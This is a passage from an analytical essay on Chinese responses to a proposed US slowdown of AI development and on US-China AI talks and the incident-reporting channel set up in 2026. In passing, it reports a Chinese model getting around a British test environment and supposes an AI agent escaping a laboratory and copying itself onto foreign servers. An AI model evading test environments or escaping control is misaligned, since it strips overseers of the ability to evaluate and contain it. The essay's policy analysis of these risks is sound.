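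Stan also quotes the commerce ministry, via the party-owned *Global Times*, as calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". This second-hand quotation is weaker evidence than Guo's briefing. The ministry's reasoning is also weak, because it treats a company head's essay as American policy when Trump had dismissed the slowdown. He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that "whoever wins AI wins".

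Chinese diplomats have blamed American companies for developing AI without enough control. In an interview carried by Nairobi Law Monthly, Zhang Hanhui, the ambassador to Russia, told the Russian news agency TASS that the United States had let AI "grow unchecked" for profit and global dominance. He cited chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves and an attacker who used ChatGPT to plan the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in early 2025. He mentioned no later events, so the interview may predate the slowdown dispute. Zhang spoke for the state, but he was addressing a foreign audience and making China look responsible by comparison. His complaint is also an argument for stricter control of American laboratories, which is much of what Amodei later proposed.

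The *Global Times* was harsher than the foreign ministry. Its editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and claimed the essay's real aim was to curb Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and shut China out of global governance. An editorial in a party-owned paper shows which arguments the party is willing to see published, but it does not commit the government to anything.

Two days later the newspaper extended the charge to Americans who oppose slowing down. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who say both sides want to contain China. Their claim has some support in the case of Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who had rejected a moratorium on the grounds that America would lose its edge over China. But if slowing down and refusing to slow down are both containment, no US decision about the pace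 of AI could be evidence against their claim.

Scholars have even less authority, though some made better points. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models and so has a commercial interest in restricting them. That is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims, but it does not make them false.

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, which sells AI chips, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that Americans were debating, according to Thorbecke. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel such risks too, while acknowledging the need for balance. Xu was unusually frank about Chinese AI being behind. His remark reflects a common way of learning about technology, in which engineers find faults by building the machine. That method is a poor one if the first serious fault could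 be irreversible. Chinese engineers can also study the July break-in at Hugging Face without building a model that repeats it.

### Why a slowdown looks like a trap

The Chinese objection is partly that a halt would favor the country in the lead. If both countries stopped, the one behind would stay behind. The trailing country also has reason to doubt the leader's motives if the person proposing the halt also wants tighter limits on the trailing country's chips.

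To see when a slowdown would help the leader, suppose the best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one and developers in both countries normally advance at the same speed.

| What happens over 90 days | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| Both countries wait | Six months |
| Only the Americans wait | Three months |
| Only the Americans wait, but chip controls halve China's speed | Four and a half months |

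A slowdown preserves the American lead only if China joins it; otherwise, China would catch up. This is why Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. In the last case, the lead would return to six months within another 90 days and keep growing after that. The lasting damage to China would come from the chip controls, so the *Global Times* has a better case against them than against the wait.

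The example leaves out things that could make a joint slowdown worse for China. American companies could keep buying chips and building data centres during the slowdown, then restart with more computing power. Export controls would make it hard for China to do the same. But the slowdown would also give Chinese engineers time to study published American methods and make better use of the chips they have. It is unclear which effect would be larger, but a Chinese official could reasonably worry about the first.

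Chinese officials also treat development as a form of security. The party has a saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. With AI, the risks include losing access to foreign models when a country has none of its own, and losing a war because its army has worse AI. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots at an institute in Shenzhen, observed that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A government that thinks this way will find it as hard to ask its own companies to wait as to trust a rival's companies.

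The *Global Times* used the safety argument against the Americans, warning in an editorial that excluding China from innovation would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of ...". The warning has some merit, because isolated laboratories may repeat others' mistakes. But companies can exchange information about accidents without selling each other chips. The benefit the editorial describes comes from sharing safety research, which a slowdown would not prevent.

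American policy has given China reasons for suspicion, though it has been less consistent than the *Global Times* implies. Before the May summit, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to The Next Web, though none had yet shipped. At about the same time, Congress was considering tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire advised the government to combine a narrow safety dialogue with "maximum pressure" through export controls, arguing that Beijing would not negotiate on safety in good faith. A Chinese negotiator who reads this will find it harder to believe that safety talks are only about safety.

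### If the warnings are sincere

The Chinese reply deals with who benefits from a slowdown but mostly ignores whether AI is becoming too hard to control. Even if Amodei wants to protect his company and his country's lead, the most capable models may still need more testing than they get.

Beijing prefers to write rules faster and make them more adaptable. That is probably enough for AI companions, content labels and ordinary agents, since people can correct mistakes in those products. It is much less convincing for the self-accelerating AI that TC260 warns about in its latest framework, which could change too fast for even yearly revisions.

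Self-acceleration also weakens the complaint that a slowdown favours the leader. When AI speeds up its own development, a small lead can become a large one, because the better model does more of the work on its successor. China would then have most to fear from an American laboratory that did not wait. Amodei's delay of 60 to 90 days would apply just when a stronger model starts helping to build the next, so China might gain from the delay even if the rule bound only American companies.

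Chinese companies are also approaching the risks that Xu thought they had not yet faced. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected Chinese models to soon have capabilities comparable to American ones "and pose comparable risks", wherever companies build them. Kimi K3 had already got around a British test environment in August. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China, and this competition gives developers little reason to wait if their rivals don't.

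China could adopt several of Amodei's proposals without accepting a slower pace or an American lead. It could send independent evaluators into its laboratories, or require outside tests before a company uses a new model to train the next one. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed embedding independent monitors in companies, which Anthropic advocates. Chinese companies would object that rivals abroad did not face the same delay. But these measures would take much less time and money than a pause, and the state would learn what China's most capable models can do.

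### Chinese voices for restraint

No Chinese official or leading company seems to have supported the American proposals publicly. The clearest Chinese support for being ready to stop AI development predates the dispute. In a 2024 *Science* article, the Tsinghua scholars Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan and their foreign co-authors wrote that governments must be prepared to halt the development of exceptionally capable AI if it shows worrying abilities. This conditional halt is closer to Amodei's proposed power to block risky training than to a general pause. It would apply to whichever country's model reached the threshold, which partly answers the complaint that slowing development protects the leader.

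Some of the caution comes from the companies themselves. DeepSeek, which is developing agents, warned in a recent paper that their behaviour can be "untrustworthy". The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was one of the paper's authors. The paper does not propose developing agents more slowly.

A DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, published a more revealing blog post on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, and it went viral. Liu writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, and he expected AI to match his work within six months or a year. In Irene Zhang's translation (*How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026), he explains that if he slackened or sabotaged his company's training, other companies would carry on and his career would end anyway. He wrote, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

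Liu describes everyone as possibly preferring to slow down, but nobody being able to risk doing it alone. An agreement binding all the companies would solve this problem. Liu instead concluded that the best AI should be open and cheap for everyone, because he does not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to provide it and especially fears Anthropic controlling the most advanced systems. The requests for chip controls may therefore have reduced support for the slowdown among Chinese engineers who share the worries behind it.

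Chinese diplomats ask for restraint in military AI. In September, Sun Lei, China's deputy representative to the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with it to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. He did not extend the argument to the civilian laboratories whose models armies may later use.

### From Geneva to the summits of 2026

The two governments had talked about AI before, with little result. A former American official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* recalled that Beijing at first gave the idea of talks a "cold shoulder" because it was unhappy about export controls. The official said Beijing agreed to talk after seeing that other countries expected leadership from the two strongest powers and that talking had little downside.

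According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks in May 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Official engagement on AI safety then stopped until 2026.

| Meeting in 2026 | What the two sides announced on AI |
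|---|---|
| Beijing, 13 to 15 May | A government-to-government dialogue |
| Washington, 23 to 25 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round in November, and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | No new agreement on AI is known; Xi urged joint work on its risks |

The May agreement had little substance. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Guo said that the two countries, as major AI powers, should jointly promote AI's development and governance. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, counted talks on "AI protocols" among the meeting's three most important achievements. "Standard guardrails" were also mentioned, but The Next Web found that the governments had not publicly agreed what those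 would cover.

Two weeks after the summit, a *People's Daily* commentary welcomed cooperation but attached conditions to it, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026). Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* also describes a complaint in Chinese state media that the United States had conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Chinese officials were making the same connection between safety and chips that had divided the two sides in Geneva.

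Economic officials from the two countries then discussed AI at talks in New York before the September summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed sharing information about risks and warning each other early of threats. The foreign ministry had criticised "threat narratives" a week earlier, so the dispute over the slowdown evidently did not stop the two governments from discussing AI risks.

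In Washington, Xi told Trump that AI "must be kept under human control", repeating a demand he had made in Shanghai in July. Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity and was reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken the American lead. Judging by the public record, Xi takes the danger more seriously than Trump does. But Xi did not offer to limit any Chinese model, and neither leader asked the other to slow down.

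### The channel for reporting AI incidents

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced on 26 September that China and the United States would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House published almost the same commitment but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese announcement kept "AI". Since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI generally, the two versions probably cover the same systems.

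Neither announcement defined an incident. On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement "firmly in command". ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that none of this included a commitment to slow development.

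EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that a week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about its own models. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a laboratory and began copying itself onto American servers, for example, Beijing could call at once with the model's name, the methods it was using and a way to stop it. The channel would be much less useful if officials first spent two days deciding whether the escape was serious enough to report, or worried that the Americans would treat it as an attack.

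Beijing also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. A Chinese company may have no duty to tell regulators about a near miss in its laboratory, so the most useful early warnings might never reach the government. Better reporting rules inside China would strengthen the channel. So would direct contact between engineers, which Thorbecke thinks would be more productive than relying on governments.

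Past hotlines have a mixed record. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the Pentagon tried to use a crisis line and Beijing declined the call. An AI channel might work better when both countries face the same runaway system, because neither would benefit from silence. It would be most likely to fail when one side suspects the other of causing the incident deliberately. Even a reliable channel helps only after something has gone wrong, whereas a slowdown or a test before release is meant to prevent the incident.

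Beijing does not want the dialogue to become the main forum for AI rules. When a journalist asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global governance, Guo said the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This fits China's campaign for the UN and WAICO, where it can count on more support than in bilateral talks with the United States.

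### After Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not narrow the disagreement. Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. It is unclear whether the round of AI talks promised for November took place separately from the summit. As of 20 November, neither government appeared to have reported using the incident channel.

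The dispute over chips also continued. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved problems. On the day of the meeting, a US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Amodei had asked for action on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in September. Washington had now adopted one of his measures against China while Trump continued to reject the slowdown, which made it harder for anyone in Beijing to argue that the proposal was about safety. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the thaw between the two countries.
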